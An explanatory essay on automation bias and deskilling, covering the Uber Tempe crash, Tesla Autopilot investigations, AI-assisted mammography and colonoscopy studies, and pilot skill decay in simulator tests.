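Automation bias can occur even when the person is paying attention. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer that prompted them when something needed attention. Students without the computer responded to 97% of the events they were supposed to notice. Students with it responded to only 59% of the same events when it failed to prompt them. When the computer recommended something that the instruments contradicted, they followed it about 65% of the time, although the researchers had told them that only the instruments were always right.

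Students know less than pilots and have less at stake, but the experiment is still useful because it separates two errors: doing nothing because the machine gives no alert, and doing the wrong thing because the machine recommends it. In one recent experiment, radiologists were more prone to one of these errors than the other.

### The seconds after an alarm

A person who notices a problem or hears an alarm still needs time to work out what is happening. In *"Take over!"* (2013), Christian Gold and colleagues put 32 people in a simulated self-driving car, gave them something else to do, and then asked them to take over either five or seven seconds before the car reached an obstacle. Those given five seconds reacted sooner but worse, braking more and checking their mirrors less before changing lanes.

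Having both hands on the wheel is a poor sign that a driver is ready. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation switched off. When Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) let drivers take over in their own time, with no emergency, they took from about 2 to 26 seconds. A system designed for the average driver will give slower drivers too little time.

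A Level 3 car lets its driver look away, so it has to give enough warning to cover this delay, while a Level 2 car may give no warning.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat to take over if it failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

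| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | Vasquez looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects Herzberg and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discards its record of her movement each time |
| 1.2 | The software recognises that a crash is imminent and holds off braking for one second |
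| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | The car sounds an alert and begins a plan to slow down gently |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the wheel |

Uber's engineers added the one-second delay because they worried that the car would brake hard for hazards that did not exist. The delay gave the software time to check and the operator time to act, but the car did not alert the operator when it began. If braking within its limits could no longer prevent the crash, the software would not brake hard even to make the crash less severe. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own automatic braking to avoid radar interference. In a later test on a closed course, a standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

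The design therefore relied almost entirely on Vasquez to respond in an emergency. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond in time. Vasquez had been looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and had looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Records from her phone showed that it was streaming video for the whole trip. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports her lawyers' account that the video was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging app on another phone.

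The arrangement had seemed to work until then. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. About 19 minutes before the crash, the software had alerted Vasquez that it was switching off, and she had taken over within three seconds. But on Mill Avenue, the car did not alert her until a fifth of a second before impact.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and called it a typical effect of complacency. It also blamed Uber, which had cut the number of operators per car from two to one about five months before the crash, and whose supervisors rarely looked at the video recordings of operators. After the crash, Uber went back to two operators, restored Volvo's automatic braking and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift.

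Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide and declined to charge Uber. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

Vasquez was testing an unfinished system, so her case is a poor guide to the cars people buy. IIHS (2024), the insurers' research group, found little evidence that partial automation in those cars prevents crashes. Its president, David Harkey, called the technology "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats".

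BMWs and Minis with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, had 25% fewer property damage claims, according to CleanTechnica (2024). Those that also had BMW's partial automation showed no significant further reduction.

Nissan's system looked better at first, when HLDI, the sister institute that analyses insurance claims, reported early evidence that it was preventing crashes. Later research found that cars with the system had lower crash rates on motorways, but also on roads with limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would hardly ever use it. The difference therefore probably came from something else, such as who bought the cars or what other equipment they had.

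A serious weakness of these studies, as CleanTechnica notes, is that the claims data do not show whether the system was on at the time of a crash or what kind of road the car was on. Since people use partial automation mainly on fast roads, thousands of car-park scrapes could hide a real benefit or harm there. A result near zero could mean that the systems do very little, or that they prevent some crashes while inattentive drivers cause about as many others. Such a result does, however, count against the claim that a car with a machine steering and a person watching must be safer than a car with either alone.

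### Tesla's driver assistance

Tesla's Autopilot is the most heavily investigated Level 2 system. The NTSB found that inattention and overreliance on automation contributed to a 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, that killed the driver, and to a 2018 crash in Culver City, California.

NHTSA, which can order recalls, opened its own investigation in 2021 after several Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles. It reviewed 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. The agency also found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a role. Drivers therefore failed to intervene in many cases where they could have, but without a comparison by miles driven on similar roads, we can't tell from these counts whether Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving.

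In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, to add more prominent warnings and stricter checks that drivers were paying attention. The following April NHTSA closed its investigation and opened another into whether the recall had worked, because cars with the update had also crashed. In October 2024 it opened an inquiry into Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving, which also requires supervision, after crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. A year later it opened another, covering about 2.9 million cars, into reports that cars using the system had run red lights and broken other traffic laws.

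Juries have disagreed about who is to blame. Two California juries cleared Tesla in 2023. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash and the driver two-thirds. The driver, who was using Autopilot, had bent down to find a dropped phone and driven through a junction, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it punitive damages. Tesla argued that no car could have prevented the crash because the driver had his foot on the accelerator, and said it would appeal.

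### What a camera can see

Many cars now use a camera to check whether the driver is looking at the road. Older systems only measured whether the driver's hands were moving the wheel, which a person can do while reading a message. After the Tempe crash, Uber installed a camera system that alerts both the operator and a supervisor if the operator looks away for several seconds.

The Tempe timeline suggests how much a camera's alerts could help. Vasquez looked down six seconds before impact, and stopping in time required braking about two seconds before impact. An alert after three seconds would have left her about one second to look up, see Herzberg and brake. But she had already looked down for at least three seconds seven times in the previous three minutes, and alerting her and her supervisor then would have done more good.

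A camera cannot detect whether drivers understand what they are seeing. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues put drivers on a test track in a car that steered itself very reliably and reminded them to keep watching. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Then the car failed to avoid an obstacle, either a stationary car or a large rubbish bag, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) drove into it while looking at it. Many had expected the car to deal with it. Cameras can therefore prevent distraction like that seen in Tempe, but they do much less to prevent misplaced trust.

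### When the software misses a cancer

Radiologists don't have to react within seconds, so mammography shows whether automation bias persists when people have time to think. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories for how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers chose a category to show with each mammogram and presented it as an AI system's suggestion. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

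Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Experience therefore helped, although the very experienced group had only five people, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

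Part of the fall may reflect correct suggestions helping the radiologists, because the experiment compared mammograms with right and wrong suggestions. It does not show how well they would have done with no suggestion. It also counted choosing a neighbouring category as a mistake, even if that might have made little difference to the patient. *Augmentation or erosion?* also cautions that the radiologists were responding to a simulated product with an artificial error rate.

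In a newer experiment with real software, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026, *Automation bias in action*) tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases unaided, then read them again at least six weeks later with software that marked suspicious areas. The researchers had chosen many cases that the software got wrong, including 14 cancers it had missed and 14 healthy women it had wrongly flagged.

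On the cancers the software had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, or from roughly ten of the 14 to five or six. The readers also looked at slightly fewer points per second on these images (0.44 compared with 0.47), perhaps because the lack of a mark made them search less. That difference is probably too small to explain the whole fall.

False alarms did not mislead the readers in the same way. On healthy women whom the software had wrongly marked, their specificity rose from 21% without the software to 39% with it. One explanation is that experienced readers are good at dismissing a mark once they have looked at it, but cannot reconsider an area that nothing has drawn their attention to. The scores shown with the marks may also have reassured them, since some were very low. In one example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance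 on mammography*, six of the ten readers wrongly flagged a healthy woman when unaided, but only two did after the software marked three areas with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%.

Both results could have a simpler explanation. All ten readers did the unaided round first, and they may have become less willing to recall anyone by the second round, because of the software or for some other reason. They would then have found fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes a similar pattern in another test set, where software lowered sensitivity by 7% and raised specificity by 28%.

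False alarms may mislead less experienced people more easily. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for bulging blood vessels. When the software wrongly marked something, the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%.

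### From small test sets to the clinic

All these experiments are small and contain far more errors than a clinic would see. The software was wrong in 28 of Taib's 60 cases. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, adds that the study tested one company's product and that its readers had little experience working with AI. Test sets also contain far more cancer than real screening does. Wolfe raised this problem about an earlier eye-tracking study, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2025). That study found that software made radiologists more accurate overall.

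These differences could make the bias worse or milder in a clinic than in a test. Readers who see the software fail every few minutes may learn to distrust it, so the bias could be worse in a clinic where the software is nearly always right. But readers may also take more care with a real patient than with a test.

Readers using software can also find far fewer of the cancers it misses and still find more cancers overall. Suppose the software misses 15% of cancers, and readers' sensitivity for those cancers is 32 percentage points lower when they use it. Overall sensitivity then falls by about 5 points (0.15 × 32). To make up for this, the readers would have to find about 6 points more of the other 85%, which the software has marked for them. In MASAI, which tested real screening, sensitivity was higher with the software, so any harm from automation bias was smaller than the gains. But the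 radiologists in the calculation above are valuable mainly because they use the software's marks, and they have become considerably worse at catching the cancers it misses.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argues that the person nearest a complex system, such as its supervisor, can take the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. She coined the term "moral crumple zone" after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She examined the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France flight 447, where public accounts stressed the operators' mistakes and paid less attention to the designs that had confused them or left them out of practice.

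The Tempe case fits her description in some ways. Uber decided to rely on one person, switch off a braking system and not review the recordings, but only Vasquez faced criminal charges. "The defendant had one job and one job only," the prosecutor told the judge, according to NHPR. Vasquez's lawyer said that Uber had made a crash inevitable by putting her in the car alone.

However, Elish's argument is strongest when the supervisor could not have prevented the failure. Vasquez probably could have prevented the crash, because she had a few seconds to react but was looking at something else. The lawyer and the prosecutor may both have been right about different things. One attentive person could have stopped the car that night, but a company that puts hundreds of people in the same seat, shift after shift, can be nearly certain that one of them will be looking away when they need to intervene.

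Defenders of human supervision reply that accountability needs a person. Software cannot give evidence or lose a licence, so people harmed by an automated decision may have nobody to hold to account. A driver or doctor who expects to answer for the result may also check more carefully. Thomas Dratsch suggested that feeling accountable could reduce automation bias in radiologists.

This is a good reason to hold someone accountable, but that person does not have to be the one watching. The Miami jury divided responsibility between a driver and a manufacturer, and courts could also consider the responsibility of the managers who decide how many people watch, for how long and with what equipment. In Tempe, those managers had months to think about the risk, far longer than the seconds Vasquez had to respond.

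## How quickly unused skills fade

A supervisor who notices a failure in time still has to know how to do the task. Critics of partial automation often warn that people lose their skills when a machine does the work, but this can refer to several problems, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

*Ontological deskilling*, a 2026 paper on medical expertise, describes the usual explanation of deskilling, which is that people get fewer chances to repeat a task and learn from correction once a machine takes it over. Refresher training can help them because they are relearning something they once knew. It does much less for trainees who have relied on the machine from the start, a problem called never-skilling. They need the whole course, including many cases worked without help and with feedback.

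People can also keep a skill but not use it, because they expect the machine to help. In the eye-tracking experiment by Taib and colleagues, for example, British mammogram readers found fewer of the cancers that the software had missed when they read with it than when they read without it. They had presumably not forgotten how to read a mammogram between the two rounds, so a refresher course would probably have helped them little, and changing when the software shows its marks might help more.

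Switching the machine off helps show whether a person still has a skill, has let it decay, or never learned it. If performance recovers at once, the person still had the skill. If it recovers after a little practice, the skill had decayed. If recovery takes about as long as training a beginner, the person probably never had it. Few studies follow people long enough to run this test properly.

### Sixteen pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator

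Aviation has the longest record of research on fading skills, because regulators have to decide how long pilots may go without flying. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments, had them stop flying for four months, and then tested them again. Their ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls had held up well, but their memory for procedures had declined, as had their ability to picture where the aircraft was and recognise an abnormal situation.

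Airline pilots have a different problem, since they fly all the time but leave much of the flying to computers. Stephen Casner, a NASA psychologist, led the best-known study of what this does to them, as Werfelman recounts in *Use It or Lose It* (2015). In 2014 Casner and colleagues reported tests of 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, who had an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours each. All of them had once learned to navigate by radio beacon, and none had practised it recently. Only two said they even sometimes flew with both the autopilot and the flight director off. (The flight director is a display that tells the pilot which way to steer.)

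The researchers removed the automation in stages. The pilots first flew with all of it on, then by hand while following the flight director, then by hand using only the basic instruments. In a separate test they navigated without the flight management computer, which normally tracks the aircraft's position and steers it along the route. A second pilot carried out instructions but gave no advice, so mistakes a real colleague might have caught went uncorrected.

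The pilots' hand-flying skills held up fairly well. While arriving at the airport, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude 2% of the time with full automation and 10% of the time in each of the hand-flown conditions. They missed an assigned speed by more than 10 knots 8% of the time with full automation, 23% when following the flight director, and 15% on basic instruments. With only 48 assignments in each condition, these differences could easily be due to chance. On the final approach, the few pilots who left the correct path noticed quickly and abandoned the landing. Pilots had more trouble during the busy climb after an abandoned landing, when they missed 12 of 32 target speeds on basic instruments, compared with 2 of 32 with the flight director.

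The pilots did much worse at navigation. Nearly all of them could tune a radio beacon and fly to it, so they had not forgotten how to operate the equipment. But seven of the 16 misjudged where to abandon the landing if they could not see the runway, and six then flew the wrong heading. Four had not set the final course printed on their chart, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

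The researchers also made some instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that would normally have warned the pilots.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Consequence | Identified the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 100% | 69% | 75% strayed from their altitude | 81% |
| Heading indicator wrong | 94% | 63% | 38% strayed from their heading | 56% |
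| All airspeed readings wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% came close to stalling | 94% |

Noticing the fault was therefore easier than dealing with it. When the airspeed readings were false, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times before they resolved the problem, and one set it off 13 times.

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20.0% of the time with full automation, 11.7% when they flew by hand with the flight director, and 6.9% on basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner's team suggested that pilots keep their navigation skills if they follow what the computer is doing, rather than programming it and then ignoring it.

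That explanation is plausible, but a correlation among 16 people cannot establish it. Pilots who find navigation difficult or dull may let their minds wander for that reason. The researchers also tested each pilot only once, so they inferred the decline from the pilots' past training rather than measuring it. Some pilots may never have been good at diagnosing faulty instruments. Those who said they sometimes practised it at their airline did no better than the rest, perhaps because the practice covered only a few familiar faults.

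### Why other studies found a loss in hand-flying

Two other studies suggest that hand-flying skills fade more easily without practice. Matt Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) found that airline pilots who had recently flown more by hand controlled the aircraft more precisely in a simulator, while total experience made little difference. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann had 126 randomly chosen airline pilots fly an approach by hand on basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few landings a month, followed the correct path less closely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice again predicted performance better than years of experience.

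These results conflict with Casner's less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. Casner's team counted only errors big enough to matter in operation, such as being 300 feet off altitude. The other studies measured how far pilots strayed from the ideal path, which can reveal a loss of precision long before it leads to a dangerous mistake. Casner's study had only 16 pilots, so it could also have missed a moderate decline. Together, the studies suggest that pilots who stop flying by hand lose some precision but can still fly safely in ordinary conditions. They may have a much smaller margin for error when they are also trying to work out what has gone wrong.

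None of the studies of working airline pilots randomly assigned pilots to more or less practice. Long-haul pilots differ from short-haul pilots in other ways, including their aircraft and perhaps their fatigue, which may explain some of the gap.

### Air France 447 and Asiana 214

Investigators gave more complicated explanations for two crashes that people worried about deskilling often cite as proof that pilots can no longer fly by hand.

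On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, making the airspeed readings unreliable for about a minute. The autopilot switched off, and so did the protection that normally keeps an Airbus from stalling. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to nearly 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot switched off.

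The French investigation bureau, the BEA, criticised the co-pilot's handling and the crew's failure to recognise the stall, but it did not conclude that the crew had lost a skill. The co-pilots had never trained in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude, where it is more sensitive to the controls, or in handling unreliable speed readings there, so this is closer to never-skilling than to deskilling. The BEA also examined the surprise of the failure and some confusing signals in the cockpit. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed became too low for the computers to accept, so it could start again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

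In Casner's simulator test five years later, 15 of the 16 pilots came close to stalling when given false airspeed readings, and at least half had trouble making sense of the readings or responding to the stall warning. The pilots were experienced captains and first officers, so their similar trouble suggests that the Air France crew were not unusually bad pilots.

Asiana flight 214 hit a sea wall short of the runway at San Francisco on 6 July 2013, and three of the 307 people aboard died. The weather was clear, but the radio signal that normally guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent by eye. The captain flying was experienced but new to the Boeing 777, and an instructor sat beside him. While trying to correct the descent, the captain unintentionally put the automatic throttle into a mode in which it no longer controlled the speed. The crew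 did not notice how slow the aircraft had become until it was too late to climb away.

The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the crew for mismanaging the descent, failing to monitor the speed and abandoning the landing too late. It also criticised the complexity of the automatic controls and the way Boeing and Asiana had explained them. Lack of practice explains more here than in the Air France case. Asiana encouraged its pilots to use as much automation as possible, and the board thought the captain would probably have noticed the falling speed and added power if he had flown the 777 by hand more during training. But he had also misunderstood the throttle, and more hand-flying would not necessarily have corrected that.

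Accident statistics have the same ambiguity. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, counted 73 cases of airliners going out of control in flight between 2010 and 2024. In 41 of them (56%), the reports cited poor manual flying, late recognition of what the aircraft was doing, or wrong control inputs. Pilots can make these errors because they are out of practice, but also because they are startled, tired or misled by an instrument. The 56% is therefore better read as an upper limit on the share of cases involving lost skill than as an estimate.

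### The Polish colonoscopy study

The most cited evidence from medicine comes from colonoscopy. A doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel and checks the video for polyps. Software can analyze the same video and draw a box around anything suspicious. Researchers judge endoscopists by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

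Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the date determined whether the software was on or off, so the endoscopists could not save it for difficult patients. The researchers compared only unaided examinations, from the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. Because the study compared the same 19 doctors without help at two different times, it could show changes in their own ability. Most trials of medical software cannot do this, because they compare people with and without help at the same moment.

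The doctors' adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 colonoscopies) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69). Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

A fall of that size within three months would be alarming if the software caused it. But other changes can distort a before-and-after comparison, and there were some at these centres. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme at the start of 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with the software. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no record of how long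 each doctor spent looking. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this missing information important and notes that the paper does not make clear how patients came to be in the later group.

Budzyń and colleagues acknowledged most of these problems. They replied that the later group included more men and more sedated patients, which should have raised the detection rate, and that experienced doctors would not normally change much in so short a time. They also adjusted for the differences that mattered in their data, which helps account for the mix of patients but does little to account for haste.

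They also raised the possibility of regression to the mean, since the centres with the highest rates fell the most. A centre that has a very good quarter by chance will usually have a worse one next. This could explain why rates fell more at some centres than at others, but it should not lower the average of all four unless all of them had been lucky at once. The fall was also uneven among the doctors. The five women began at 37.5% and the 14 men at 25.2%, and both groups ended at 22.4%, so the women account for about two-thirds of the drop in detections.

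The main comparison leaves out examinations done with the software. In the later period, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a higher rate than without it but no higher than before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of such software by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance it had already weakened. But heavier workloads or different patients could also have lowered detection rates, both with and without the software, by making adenomas harder to find.

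If the software did cause the fall, a change in habits seems a more likely explanation than lack of practice, since the doctors were still doing nearly half of their examinations unaided. In a laboratory study by Troya and colleagues, people watching colonoscopy videos moved their eyes less when software was marking the polyps. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the software's marks may search less widely even when working without it. That doctor would still have the skill but not be fully using it, and might return to searching as widely as before as soon as they noticed the habit.

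In a letter to the journal, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) objected to the alarm about deskilling. They think doctors may be moving their attention to things the software cannot do, such as exposing every fold of the bowel, and that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals let the unaided skill lapse. The Polish data offer limited support for a harmless explanation. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change, and the number of cancers did not change by more than chance could explain, so the missed growths were probably mostly small. In their reply to the letters, the Polish researchers called their study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for proper trials.

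### Later studies that found no loss

A Norwegian trial came closer to testing what happens when the machine is switched off. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI software, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study, which used a slightly different measure. The Norwegian trial measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

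| | Before software | With software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did clearly better or worse afterwards than before. The inexperienced doctors' later rate looks higher, but the difference almost disappears once the model accounts for which doctor did each examination (odds ratio 1.03). Three of the seven doctors did only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase.

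Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be real but temporary, lasting while doctors alternate between working with and without software and disappearing some time after they stop using it. The two results may also conflict less than they seem to. For the experienced doctors in Norway, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The Norwegian measure excludes polyps under 5 millimetres, where a decline might be easiest to miss. The inexperienced doctors' last phase came about a year and a half after their first, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill.

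In a longer study from Yokohama, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues put software in half of a hospital's examination rooms from 2021 to 2023 and compared 4,712 matched patients. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists took part. Their unaided detection rate did not decline over the three years. Doctors who started with high rates kept improving without the software, and those who started with low rates stayed about the same. As in Norway, the doctors were gaining experience throughout, and the study had no group that never used the software to show how much they would have improved anyway.

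Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed a more troubling pattern in the Yokohama data, where doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the rooms without software and 16 in the rooms with it. They wonder whether the software's boxes draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answered that the cancers averaged about 20 millimetres across, too large for software to make much difference, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in some unrecorded way. With so few cancers, this is hard to settle. If Henry and East are right, though, the software distracts doctors while it is on, and a test of unaided skill would not detect that.

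Of the three colonoscopy studies, one found a substantial fall in doctors' performance and two did not. None randomly assigned doctors to work with or without the software. The studies do not support the claim that a few months of using AI makes experienced doctors permanently worse. A temporary loss of skill remains possible, and it would matter if the software failed or a hospital withdrew it at short notice.

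### Skills that trainees never acquire

The evidence on beginners is better in one respect, because researchers can randomly assign them to learn with or without help. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, did this at Anthropic, which sells AI models that write code. They asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them knew. Half could use an AI assistant for the tasks, and everyone then took a quiz on the library without help.

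Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* reports that the engineers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, while the others averaged 67%. The gap was particularly noticeable in debugging, a skill people need when checking AI-written code. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group did not finish significantly faster.

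How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. InfoQ (2026) reports that those who asked it to explain concepts scored 65% or more, about as well as the engineers without AI, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But the engineers chose how to use it. The ones who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able to begin with, so telling everyone to ask conceptual questions might not produce the same scores. The trial also tested people right after a short session, so it shows that those with the assistant learned less that day, but not that they would never learn.

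Studies of longer practice have not solved the problem of self-selection. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles could ask an AI for help in the middle of the session but not at the end. At the end, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, but weaker solvers may have asked for help more often. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes 10,419 users of a website for competitive programmers. Signs that users were letting AI do their practice were associated with slower improvement, except among those who had reached elite contests, most likely because contests that ban AI admit only people who have acquired the skill.

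Training with AI can also leave people better at working without it. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) looked at the first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies by each of six newly trained Polish doctors. The three who had trained with software found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the three who had trained without it. Those trained with software also found more easily overlooked flat growths and appeared to spend about a minute longer looking. The researchers suspect that frequent alerts during training had taught them to inspect the bowel more thoroughly.

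The study covers 6,000 patients, but it compares only three doctors with three others, and the doctors were not assigned to the groups at random. One unusually skilled or careless doctor could account for much of the difference. Still, the result is the opposite of what a simple theory of never-skilling predicts.

Radiology has some evidence of the same kind. Chi-Tung Cheng and colleagues (2020) tested 30 medical students on X-rays of possible hip fractures. Some practised with software that highlighted the fracture, and their accuracy without it rose from about 76% to 85%, while the other students went from 76% to 79%. The first group also got an extra round of practice, which may explain part of the gain, and students have much more room to improve than radiology trainees. Good evidence on trainees is scarce. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists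 followed the AI's wrong suggestions more often than their seniors did. That makes them poor at catching the AI's mistakes for now, but the experiment did not test what they would learn from years of working with AI.

The programmers did worse and the students and young endoscopists did better, perhaps because the software left the programmers less to do themselves. An assistant that writes the code takes away the practice, while a learner shown a box around a polyp or a fracture still has to look at it and decide whether the software is right. The box also gives beginners a kind of feedback, which they otherwise get little of in these fields. If this is right, software that reports normal scans by itself would be riskier for trainees than software that marks suspicious areas, though nobody has compared the two directly.

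### Time course and recovery

Winfred Arthur and colleagues (1998) combined earlier experiments on people who had learned a skill and then stopped using it. Performance had barely changed just after training, but after more than a year without practice it was about 1.4 standard deviations lower, so the average person did worse than roughly 92% of people had done at the end of training. Performance declined less on physical tasks than on mental ones. But most of these people had learned the skill only recently, and skills that people have practised for years fade more slowly.

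Some writers want a more exact timetable. Leonidov models a pilot's skill after *t* months without practice as

*R*(*t*) = *R*(0) · e^(−λ*t*)

where *R*(0) is the starting level and λ sets how fast it declines. If mental skills fall by 30% in four months, as Leonidov assumes, λ is about 0.089, and a pilot would drop below 80% of the starting level after two and a half months. The formula is reasonable, but the 30% has no good basis. Leonidov credits it to Casner's study, which tested each pilot once and so measured no rate of decline at all. An airline that scheduled practice by this curve might happen to choose a sensible interval, but it should not trust the arithmetic.

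The pilot studies provide stronger evidence for the overall pattern than for any specific rate of decline. Well-learned movements last longest, though they lose precision within weeks or months. Pilots sooner lose the ability to keep track of a changing situation, remember the next step and work out why two instruments give different readings. People also need these skills most when automation fails. By analogy, drivers who let the car steer for years would probably still be able to steer, but might become slower to anticipate what other road users will do. No study of drivers comparable to Casner's exists yet.

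Researchers know even less about recovery. People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, so a few practice sessions may restore much of what a pilot or doctor has lost. The Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss after giving up the software, but the researchers averaged each doctor's results over the last phase, so a dip in the first week or two would hardly show. A hospital whose software suddenly fails would need to know how its doctors perform in that early period. Nobody followed the Polish doctors to see whether their detection rate recovered.

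Most employers would not notice a loss of this kind, because they see only how well people work with the machine's help. In the logic-puzzle study, people consistently scored higher while using AI than they later did alone. The largest datasets on AI use would not reveal the loss either. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that they contain millions of interactions but no measure of what anyone learned, while the experiments that do measure learning rarely have more than about a thousand participants.

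## Training and design that keep operators competent

People who favor investing in operators reply that skill and attention both last if someone pays to maintain them. The two need different treatment, because practice can restore a lost skill but does little for a radiologist who has merely stopped searching areas the software leaves unmarked.

| Remedy | What it mainly maintains | Where the best evidence comes from |
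|---|---|---|
| Regular practice without the machine | Skill | Simulator tests of working pilots |
| Planted test cases | Attention | Airport records and covert tests |
| Deciding before seeing the machine's answer | Attention, perhaps skill | Short experiments, some with clinicians |
| Showing how unsure the machine is | Attention | A reading study with mammograms |
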